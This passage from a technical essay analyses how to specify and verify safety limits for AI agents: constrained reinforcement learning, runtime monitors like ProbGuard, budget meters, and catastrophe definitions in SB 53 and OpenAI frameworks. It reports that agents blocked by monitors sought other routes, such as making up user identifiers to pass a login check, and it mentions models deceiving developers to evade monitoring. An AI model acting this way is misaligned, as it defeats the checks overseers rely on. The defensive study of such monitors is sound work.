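This last conversion still requires the agent to track its running cost, as in state augmentation, because the limit on each step depends on what earlier steps cost. With a budget of $1,000, the second step may cost up to $700 if the first cost $300, but only $100 if the first cost $900. Wachi and colleagues consider limits on single steps easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. That is plausible for limits fixed in advance, such as a speed limit, but less so for limits that depend on past spending.

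### Why most methods limit the average

The survey lists more than twenty methods for limiting the average total cost, four for joint chance constraints and two for almost-sure budgets. Averages are popular because they add up. For any price λ on cost,

E[total reward] − λ·E[total cost] = E[total of (reward − λ·cost)].

In the Lagrangian method, a training program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at each step and can then use any ordinary learning algorithm. It raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ if the average is below it. The policy doesn't need to know the cost accumulated so far, because there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state.

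A limit on average cost permits rare catastrophes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that the best policy under such a limit may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

They compared two versions of their learning method on a simulated car that has to reach a goal without running up safety costs. The first version limited the average cost and kept it slightly below the budget, but many runs went over, some reaching more than double the budget. The second penalized only the cost above the budget, like the surcharge on overruns discussed under variance. Its overruns were close to zero on average, and it earned only a little less reward. Earlier methods with stricter constraints had also done better, even on benchmarks that score only the average cost.

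An agent can meet a limit on average and still have bad runs, even when the environment has no randomness. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum from different starting positions. The agents trained with two standard methods met the limit on average by favouring safety from some positions and the task from others.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99, a loss of $1,000,000 at step 1,000 counts as only $43, so an agent can satisfy the constraint by causing the damage late in a run. Discounting is standard in reinforcement learning because it keeps totals finite over endless runs. It may be harmless for rewards, but it is a strange way to measure damage, because a deleted backup is worth as much on the last day of a job as on the first.

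### Getting a probability out of an average

A designer who has to use an average can choose the costs so that the limit also bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a recipe for runs of N steps and an allowed probability δ:

- An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N.
- A safe step costs −δ/N.
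- The average total must be at most 0.

Each step contributes −δ/N, so these terms add up to −δ over the run. Without discounting, the constraint therefore limits the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ.

With discounting, the guaranteed bound is δ·κ instead of δ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ for k from 0 to N − 1. If γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1%, the bound is 0.17% for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A designer can restore the original bound by dividing the allowance δ/N by κ, but for 1,000 steps this makes the allowance about 2,300 times smaller.

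A limit on average cost can be converted into a limit on probability, but not the other way around. As with the leaked password, a policy can meet the limit on probability and still exceed the limit on average cost.

Mestres and colleagues used a version of this cost to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. They had also tried constraining the probability directly, but this tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each run yields only one yes or no. Their cost rises as the robot gets close to an unsafe state, so the training program receives a signal before the robot reaches one.

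In the squatting task, ordinary training with a safety penalty worked about as well as the new method when the penalty was the right size. That size varied a lot between tasks, and the researchers knew no way to choose it in advance. Their experiments didn't meet all the conditions of their theorems, such as the required number of sample runs, so the theorems' guarantees don't apply to the trained robots.

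### Policies that fail on purpose

A direct limit on the probability of failure can have a perverse effect when the agent also tries to minimize cost. If failed runs incur little cost, the lowest-cost policy fails as often as the limit allows.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a single decision. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 and always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost tosses a coin to decide whether to try. Always trying would succeed in 50% of runs but double the expected cost.

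The server model contains the same incentive. Deleting files is free, and losing the backup ends the job without further cost. Suppose the company wants the lowest average cost with at most a 0.1% chance of losing the backup. The optimal policy follows "always delete" in about 45% of runs and "always pause" in the others. Its average cost is about $23, compared with $32.78 for "always pause", and it takes all the risk that ε allows. The company could remove the incentive by charging the agent more than about $9,800 for losing the backup, because each deletion saves $195 on average and has a 2% chance of losing the backup.

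Schmid and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to avoid obstacles and reach a target with probability 0.6, using as little drive effort as possible. Under the usual objective, which averages the effort over all runs, the robot often stayed near the start and never reached the target. They then changed the objective so that failed runs no longer counted. The table gives each policy's average effort over 1,000 simulated runs.

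| Course | Usual objective: all runs | Failed runs | Successful runs | Changed objective: all runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

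The robot's failed runs under the usual objective accumulated almost no cost because it hardly moved. Under the changed objective, it failed only while attempting risky shortcuts, and its successful runs accumulated less cost on every course.

The changed objective gives failed runs a cost of zero and also lets the optimizer leave out high-cost successful runs, as long as the runs it keeps still reach the required 60%. If only failed runs had zero cost, a robot that had already accumulated a high cost could erase it by crashing. Under the changed objective, a high-cost run counts as zero whether or not it ends in a crash, so the robot has no reason to crash. The optimizer needs each run's total cost to decide which runs to leave out, so the state had to include the running cost.

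Whether deliberate failure matters depends on what counts as failure. Schmid and colleagues contrast a building that gets a few degrees too warm in summer with an airline that minimizes fuel. The building's owner may want to save money by giving up some comfort, but the fuel an airline saves is irrelevant if the plane crashes.

### Learning with a budget in the state

*Sauté RL* forbids overruns altogether. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. It starts at the full budget d, and after a step with cost l it becomes

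z_next = (z − l)/γ.

Without discounting this is plain subtraction, and the researchers used γ = 1 for safety costs in all their experiments. (With γ = 0.99, an unspent budget of $1,000 would grow to about $23 million after 1,000 steps, which is the effect of discounting seen from the other side.)

Once the remaining budget z falls below zero, every further step carries an infinite penalty. Any policy with a finite average penalty must therefore stay within budget with probability 1, and if such a policy exists, the best policy does too. A program can't train with infinite numbers, so it uses a large penalty n instead. The best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty version as n grows.

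The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so it works with almost any algorithm. It also avoids listing every possible total. The remaining budget is an extra input to a neural network, which has to generalize from the totals in its training data to other totals. This makes large budgets feasible, but the exact guarantee no longer applies to the trained agent.

On a pendulum task, none of the new method's test runs went over budget, while the standard methods had some that did. On a harder navigation task, a few of the new method's runs also went over. The researchers describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability 1, but they tested each policy on only 100 runs. By the rule for clean runs, that excludes only a failure rate above about 3%. Raising the penalty parameter n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased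 them again, apparently because of numerical problems.

When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent in the double-pendulum task, it became overcautious and left much of the budget unused. An agent that saw the remaining budget could adapt to new limits. After training with random budgets between 5 and 100, the same policy worked for budgets of 40 and 80. But the method doesn't prevent overruns during training, when the agent is still learning how much of the budget its actions use.

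*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes several follow-ups that filled some of the gaps. Simmer, a method from the same group, changes the budget gradually during training and explored more safely in experiments. Castellano and colleagues studied how to learn the smallest budget an agent needs when each step either does damage or doesn't. A 2025 method blocks unsafe actions in the augmented model and still finds the best policy within the constraint, if the designer knows how the safety costs arise. McMahan and Zhu's hardness results also apply here, so no learning method can be both exact and fast on every model unless P = NP.

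Moghimi and Ávila Pires also put the running cost in the state, and their policy takes the budget as an input, so a company can change it without retraining. They credit Xu and Mannor with showing in 2011 that adding the accumulated reward to the state can solve models that limit the probability of a bad total. The cost-tail requirement therefore already existed in reinforcement learning, though it is missing from the list of seven.

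### Predicting violations while an agent runs

A company that buys an agent can't retrain it, but it can watch what the agent does and step in. ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built, uses the bad-state formulation for this:

1. An expert writes yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
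2. The program records runs of the agent and counts the moves between abstract states. It adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get probability zero.
3. The expert marks some states as unsafe. The safety property is that the agent never enters any of them.
4. For each state, a verification program computes the probability of staying safe from there on.
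5. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the LLM's prompt.

The monitor can do step 4 in advance and look up the answers later. Computing a probability took about 430 milliseconds, but looking it up took less than 50, even with 32 states.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model.

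| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was safer, but at least 87% of runs then ended with neither a violation nor a finished task.

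The threshold doesn't bound the final rate of violations. With θ = 0.9, the monitor warns the agent whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%, yet 14% of runs were still unsafe. The model's predictions can be wrong, and the LLM can ignore a warning.

Wang and colleagues also based their predictions on only 30 runs per task. They calculate that a formal guarantee for the household models needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and it would only ensure that the probabilities are within 10 percentage points of the truth. The method is far too imprecise to verify a requirement of 0.1%, though it may still be useful as an alarm.

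For a self-driving system, the monitor warned of a violation up to 15.84 seconds in advance. It raised false alarms in none of the safe test scenarios at θ = 0.3, in 75% of them at θ = 0.5, and in all of them at θ = 0.7.

### The clock behind the stove rule

ProbGuard's rule about leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on also requires a counter. The Markov chain records only whether the ten minutes are up, so a program outside the chain has to measure the time.

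For example, suppose an agent that has left the kitchen has a 20% chance of returning each minute. When it has just left, the predicted risk that it stays away for the full ten minutes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After five minutes away, the risk is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and after nine minutes it is 80%.

A chain with a single state for "away, time not up" can't represent this rise. If the program estimates its probabilities from many recorded absences, the predicted risk for the current absence stays at 11%. With θ = 0.7, a monitor with an explicit clock would step in after five minutes, when the risk first exceeds 30%, while a monitor without a clock would do nothing until the time was up.

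The clock is a small addition here because it counts whole minutes and so takes only about ten values. An explicit countdown, like the one in the driving monitor, becomes a problem only when the limit is large.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Probabilistic requirements are rare in work on LLM agents. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 use temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model. The methods in most of the others therefore can't express a requirement such as "in at most 0.1% of runs". Outside the 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues mention AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs.

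Translating the requirement into a formal language is itself hard. On one benchmark of planning problems written in plain language, the older model GPT-4o produced valid formal notation in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. A verifier can return a correct result for a wrong translation, and the company would have no reason to doubt the result.

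In the survey's most striking result, monitors of agents that handle customer transactions blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one route, agents looked for another, for example by making up user identifiers to get past a login check. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. The result comes from a single study, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

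There is also evidence that monitoring doesn't have to reduce an agent's task performance. A system called Agent-C replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. With GPT-5, it raised rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. A monitor's response after blocking an action may matter as much as how many actions it blocks.

### A meter for the budget

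Enforcing a cost budget, B, takes far less computation than predicting whether an agent will exceed it. A budget meter stores the accumulated cost, c. Before each action, it looks up the action's maximum possible cost, m, and permits the action only if c + m ≤ B. After the action, it adds the actual cost to c.

For a billion-dollar budget in cents, c fits in 37 bits, and each check takes one addition and one comparison. The meter works without probabilities or a list of states. If the values of m are right and every cost passes through the meter, no run exceeds the budget.

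To predict the chance of an overrun, a monitor like ProbGuard would need a probability for every combination of state and running cost. Exact prediction may therefore require about B entries for each state, while enforcement requires about log B digits in total. The robot of Schmid and colleagues is a small example of this difference. Its controller keeps the running cost in software as a single number, but computing the policy required a grid of 50 × 50 × 225 states, more than half a million.

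Suppose each action has a known price and the meter ends the run when the next action would exceed the budget. The probability that the meter ends the run equals P(K > B), the probability that the same agent would exceed the budget without a meter. A company that wants to know how often its jobs will stop before finishing therefore still has to compute this tail probability.

Meters work best for prices known in advance, such as storage or computing time. They fail or become awkward in several common situations:

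- **Uncertain costs.** Pausing the shop usually loses $100 but can lose $2,000. With a budget of $1,000, the meter can never permit it, even though pausing after two rentals was part of the policy least likely to exceed the budget.
- **Late costs.** If a provider reports charges an hour late and an agent can spend $20 a minute, the total can pass the limit by $1,200 before the meter reacts. The meter can avoid this by reserving the maximum cost when it permits an action and releasing the difference once the bill arrives. If several agents share a budget, they also have to share the reservations.
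- **Unmetered costs.** A leaked customer list doesn't appear on any invoice, so the meter records a cost of zero.
- **External costs.** Losses to customers or strangers may never reach the company's accounts, though a legal limit on harm could include them.
- **Harm from stopping.** An agent that runs out of money halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable. A drone can't simply stop in mid-air.

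In the server model, blocking an agent's actions can cause the damage that the company fears most. An agent that always rents has spent $940 when the disk fills for the fourth time, and the meter blocks both another rental and pausing. The agent can then only delete old files, which is free but has a 2% chance of destroying the backup.

A better meter keeps a reserve for ending the job safely. Suppose the company adds an orderly shutdown that costs $50. The agent then needs $50 in reserve in *disk full*. It needs $60 in *routine*, because the next round costs $10 and may fill the disk again. The meter permits an action only if the remaining budget, minus the most the action can cost, still covers the reserve for every state the action can lead to. The agent can now rent three times, and it shuts down at the fourth full disk at a total cost of $990.

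The reserves don't depend on how much the agent has spent, so the meter needs only one number per state. Each number is the smallest budget that some policy is certain to stay within from that state, and Ummels and Baier's algorithm computes these numbers in polynomial time. The meter would still permit the free deletion whenever at least $60 is left, so the company also has to prohibit deletion or limit the chance of losing the backup.

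## Choosing the formulation for a safety requirement

Before anyone can verify a requirement, someone has to decide which states are bad, which costs count and how large the budget is. Lawmakers and AI companies have already made some of these decisions, because their rules for the most capable AI models need a definition of catastrophe.

### Catastrophe in laws and company rules

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In the legal text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident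 in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier AI law. These definitions may not last, because Congress is considering bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan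 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate one.

Neither the California nor the New York definition gives a probability above which a risk is "material". A company that wants a formal requirement can take the budget from the law, but it has to choose the probability threshold ε itself.

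OpenAI uses two definitions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, has thresholds close to California's. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

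| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | yes |
| OpenAI, governance framework | more than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss | yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | no such limit |

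An incident with 10 deaths and 60 serious injuries would pass California's threshold but not the number in OpenAI's governance framework. (The framework gives that number as an example of severe harm, so OpenAI could still treat the incident as severe.)

### Where the sum starts and stops

All of these definitions add up harm and compare the total with a limit, as the cost-tail formulation does. Counting people is easy because the counter needs only 52 values, one for each total from 0 to 50 and one for "exceeded". A model with 1,000 listed states therefore grows to 52,000 states.

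Tracking money requires the billion-dollar counter, which would have an enormous number of values in cents but has only 1,002 in units of a million dollars. The definition joins people and money with "or", so the verifier runs both counters, which takes at most 52 × 1,002 = 52,104 copies of each original state. OpenAI's higher thresholds don't have to make verification harder, because a limit of $200 billion, counted in billions, needs only 202 values.

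The words "single incident", a late change to the bill, determine when the counter starts and when it resets to zero. The July draft, analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), set a threshold of 100 people and counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the threshold was 50 people and only "single incident" remained.

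Suppose an agent steals $10 million from each of 150 companies over a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. The thefts could well form one scheme under the July wording, and the total would exceed the limit. Under the enacted wording, each theft may be a separate incident, at one-hundredth of the limit. Neither state's law defines "incident", so a company has to decide when one incident ends and the next begins, and a court may disagree.

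A verifier can include the reset in the model by returning the counter to zero whenever an incident ends, while keeping "exceeded" permanent. If the policy is fixed, the verifier can instead avoid building one large augmented model by computing, for each state in which an incident can begin, the probability that the incident exceeds the limit and the probability that it ends in each possible state without doing so. It then uses these probabilities to build a smaller chain that moves from incident to incident, in which exceeding the limit is an ordinary bad state.

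### Conduct that needs no sum

The conduct listed in SB 53, by contrast, reads as a bad state. Whether a model has evaded its developer's control is a yes-or-no fact that can be established without adding anything up. OpenAI's description of loss of control also reads as a bad state, since it refers to a condition in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Under SB 53, a catastrophe requires both the conduct and the harm, and

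P(listed conduct and harm above the limit) ≤ P(listed conduct).

A developer that can show that the conduct needed for a catastrophe is rare enough doesn't have to estimate the damage. This helps because the damage from a weapon, for example, happens far outside any model of the agent. But the probability of the conduct can be a very loose upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. If a model evades control in 1% of runs and one escape in a thousand ends in catastrophe, the bound is a thousand times too high.

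The reporting rules in SB 53 also contain a bad state. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report it even if nobody has been harmed.

In the July draft, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) was a critical incident in itself. The enacted law counts theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. This condition can still be recorded as one yes-or-no fact, because a single injury is enough to meet it. But the July wording would have required a report soon after the theft, while the enacted wording may not require one until the thieves have used the model to hurt someone.

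### A test in four questions

These examples suggest four questions to ask about each kind of harm an agent can do.

1. Can one event be a catastrophe by itself? If so, that event should be a bad state, or at least cost more than the whole budget.
2. Do the harms add up? Ten losses of $100 hurt a company about as much as one loss of $1,000. Leaking the same password ten times is hardly worse than leaking it once. If the harms don't add up, there is no reason to have a counter.
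3. How fine must the unit be? The best unit is the largest one that wouldn't change anybody's decision. Injured people have to be counted one by one, but hardly anyone who sets a billion-dollar limit cares about cents. If even the largest acceptable unit leaves the model too big, the company can fall back on bounds from the mean and other moments.
4. Can a meter know the cost before the agent incurs it? If so, the meter can enforce the budget in every run. If not, the company needs a cost-tail requirement.

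For some harms, such as injuries, the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, because one explosion can injure 51 people and so can 51 separate accidents.

### A specification for the server agent

The server agent can do three kinds of harm. It can lose the backup, spend the company's money on maintenance and storage, and cause customer losses, meaning sales the shop loses while paused.

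| Harm | Is one event enough? | Does it add up? | Unit | Known in advance? | Type of clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing the backup | yes | no, there is only one | none | no | bad state |
| Spending | no, the largest bill is $300 | yes | $10 | yes | hard budget |
| Customer losses | yes, a pause can lose $2,000 | yes | $100 | no | cost tail |

With the limits used so far, the specification is:

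- **Backup:** P(reach *backup gone*) ≤ 0.1%.
- **Spending:** at most $1,000 in every run, including the $50 for an orderly shutdown.
- **Customer losses:** P(customer losses > $1,000) ≤ 0.1%.

One policy that meets the requirement never deletes anything. It rents storage whenever the meter permits, pauses the shop when the meter blocks another rental, and shuts down when the meter blocks both renting and pausing.

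This agent rents the first three times the disk fills. By the fourth time, it has spent $940, so it can't rent again. It pauses the shop instead, because pausing uses none of the spending budget and the remaining $60 covers another $10 round and a shutdown. If the disk fills a fifth time, the agent has spent $950. Another pause would lead to another $10 round and leave $40, too little for a shutdown, so the meter blocks the pause and the agent shuts down, bringing its total spending to $1,000.

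The agent never loses the backup. It exceeds the limit on customer losses only if the disk fills four times and the pause turns out badly, which has probability 0.1⁴ · 0.05, or one in 200,000. One job in 100,000 ends unfinished.

Splitting the costs also lets the agent pause the shop, which was not possible under the meter when a single budget covered everything. Without pauses, the agent would have to shut down at the fourth full disk, which happens ten times as often as a fifth. The meter now handles only costs known in advance, leaving uncertain costs to the cost-tail clause.

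Even with a hard budget, the verifier sometimes needs a counter. Here the agent pauses only after the meter has blocked a rental, so the verifier has to track spending to calculate customer losses. With the shutdown as a fifth state, 101 spending totals and 12 values for customer losses, the model has at most 5 × 101 × 12 = 6,060 states.

### The case for bad states and the case for totals

A bad state is the natural choice for an irreversible act, such as deleting the only backup, because no further loss accumulates afterward. The probability of reaching that state takes polynomial time to compute, a reviewer can check the result by hand, and nobody has to assign a number to the loss.

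OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if its harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure can prevent it any more. The second condition matches a bad state almost exactly, because every path from a bad state leads to the harm. The criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly while people could still put it right. The governance framework does include one risk that can build up slowly, the manipulation of public opinion. However, OpenAI writes that its approach to assessing it is still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

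A bad-state requirement can miss gradual harm. If an agent loses $400 a thousand times, each state may look acceptable on its own, but a limit on the total loss catches the harm. This is a strong argument for using the cost-tail formulation for money, downtime and injuries, and it justifies the extra computation.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources. She quotes Toby Ord, a prominent writer on existential risk, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are only "bad in sum". An accumulative catastrophe begins with many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it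 can't recover.

In her main scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses have weakened institutions and public trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. A healthier society might have survived the same attack.

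Bad states work well for modeling decisive risk, but an accumulated cost is a poor match for accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh argues that the disruptions interact and amplify one another, so their combined effect is larger than their sum, while an accumulated cost is a plain sum. The catastrophe at the end, a collapse without recovery, is also itself a bad state. The weakness that makes the collapse likely builds up over time, and a model can represent that with a few extra states.

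Suppose a society is five setbacks away from collapse and five corrections away from full recovery. Each event is a setback with probability 0.4 and a correction with probability 0.6. This is a chain with 11 states, and the linear equations give a 12% probability of collapse. If setbacks have probability 0.6 instead, the probability of collapse is 88%. To represent a society that loses its ability to correct itself, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, one would make setbacks more likely the closer the society gets to collapse.

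Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and similar ones contain only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, organize and resist, which could slow or reverse the process. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, so they disagree largely about how strong the corrections are. In a cost model, corrections would be negative costs, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide the budget question when costs can be negative. The 11-state chain avoids this problem because its scale is bounded at both ends.

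Another difficulty is gradual harm to individual users. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the answers may make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. The scenario is hypothetical, and Li, Jiang and Liu stress that repeated use can also do people good.

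A counter that adds up the cost of each answer would miss harm that builds up over a conversation in which every answer looks harmless, because each answer would get a cost of zero. Li and colleagues call accumulation "more than a count of small failures", because the order of events matters and a later answer can undo the effect of an earlier one. Personal details that a user shares for separate tasks can also reveal more together than each does alone. A model could represent this by recording which details the assistant knows, but ten details already give 1,024 combinations. Someone would still have to measure the harm. An isolated user may have turned to the assistant because they were already isolated, so long records of use don't show whether the assistant caused the isolation.

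Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that such effects are too complex to track. She accepts that they are complex and argues that governments should therefore build monitoring systems that look for critical thresholds and early warning signs. For decisive risks she recommends central control, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do. This is sensible advice, but she leaves the threshold values to other work. Without a threshold and a way to assign costs, a company can't write a cost-tail requirement for this kind of harm.

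### Does the label only hide the threshold?

A sceptic could object that the bad-state formulation still depends on a threshold, because somebody has to decide how much damage makes a state "bad". On this view, the formulation looks simple only because somebody makes that difficult decision before the verifier starts.

Some bad-state labels depend on accumulated cost. A designer can declare "more than 50 people injured" a bad state, but a verifier can recognize that state only if the model records how many people have been injured so far. That record is the counter from state augmentation, so putting the threshold in the label doesn't remove the difficulty of the cost-tail formulation.

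Other labels depend only on what is true now, such as whether a backup exists or whether the developer can shut the model down. A label can be of this kind even if it includes a number. "The disk is more than 95% full" compares a current measurement with a limit, and recording it takes one yes-or-no fact. A designer can check a label by asking whether an inspector who arrived at that moment, without any records, could tell whether it applied. If the inspector would need records of what happened earlier, the label contains a running total.

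The sceptic is right that the label can hide a judgment. If a model keeps running for two seconds after a shutdown command, one engineer may call that evading control and another may blame a slow computer. California's definition of catastrophe excludes such trivial cases because it requires harm as well as conduct. The judgment affects whether the requirement is good, but not how long the verifier takes. Costs also involve judgment, since somebody has to decide what a lost backup is worth.

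### From one run to a million

So far, ε has limited the probability of catastrophe in one run. The definition in SB 53 concerns a developer's use and deployment of a model, which can involve an enormous number of runs. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

Even if each run has only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe (p = 10⁻⁶), the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million independent runs is about 63%.

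The server company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it runs the agent once a day and allows each run a 0.1% chance of losing the backup, the chance of losing it within a year can be as high as 31%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the company has to lower the limit for each run to 1%/365, or about 0.0027%. The policy that never deletes still meets this limit. The company may leave the clause for customer losses at 0.1%, which allows about one overrun every three years, because the shop can recover from an overrun.

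Dividing the total allowed probability of failure by the number of runs is safe even if the runs are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure in n runs is at most n·p, where p is the chance of failure in each run. For a million runs and a total allowance of 0.1%, each run gets 10⁻⁹. Nobody can confirm a probability that small by testing, because it would take about three billion runs without a failure. A computation on a model can easily check it, but the result holds only as far as the model is right.

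#### Counting failures

Some failures are tolerable if there are few of them. A company might require that more than five failures in a million runs be unlikely. Each failure adds 1 to the total, so the counter needs only seven values (0 to 5, and more than 5), and the verifier updates it once per run. A million runs take only a few million simple calculations, even if the runs have different failure probabilities. If each run fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of more than five failures is about 0.06%.

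Counting failures stays easy because the costs are small numbers. If each failure instead has its own dollar cost, the runs are like the charges of $3, $5, $6 and $7. Finding the exact probability that the total exceeds a budget is then PP-complete again, even though the runs are independent.

#### Failures with a common cause

Copies of the same agent can share a flaw. The table compares three invented situations, each with a million runs. In all three, any given run fails with probability 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of failures is 1.

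| Cause of failures | P(at least one failure) | P(more than 50 failures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each run fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶ | 63% | under 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| With probability 1%, a bad update makes each run fail with probability 10⁻⁴; otherwise nothing fails | 1% | 1% |
| With probability 10⁻⁶, a hidden flaw makes every run fail | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

A common cause makes it less likely that any failure occurs, but much more likely that many occur at once. Suppose each failure seriously injures one person. If failures are independent, more than 50 injuries will practically never happen, and if they did, they would probably count as separate incidents. If the risk is instead a bad update, the probability of more than 50 injuries is 1%, and a court could reasonably treat them as a single incident.

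A verifier that assumes independence can therefore be wrong by more than 50 orders of magnitude. Markov's inequality gives a much looser bound, but it holds however the runs depend on one another. Since the expected number of failures is 1, the probability of more than 50 failures is at most 1/51, or about 2%, in all three situations.

The verifier can get a more accurate answer by adding the common cause to the model. In the second situation, the first step determines whether the update is bad, and the runs are independent after that. The counter works as before, but separately for good and bad updates. The 1% rate of bad updates is hard to confirm, because a company may see millions of runs a year but only a few dozen updates. Even 30 updates without a problem rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10%.
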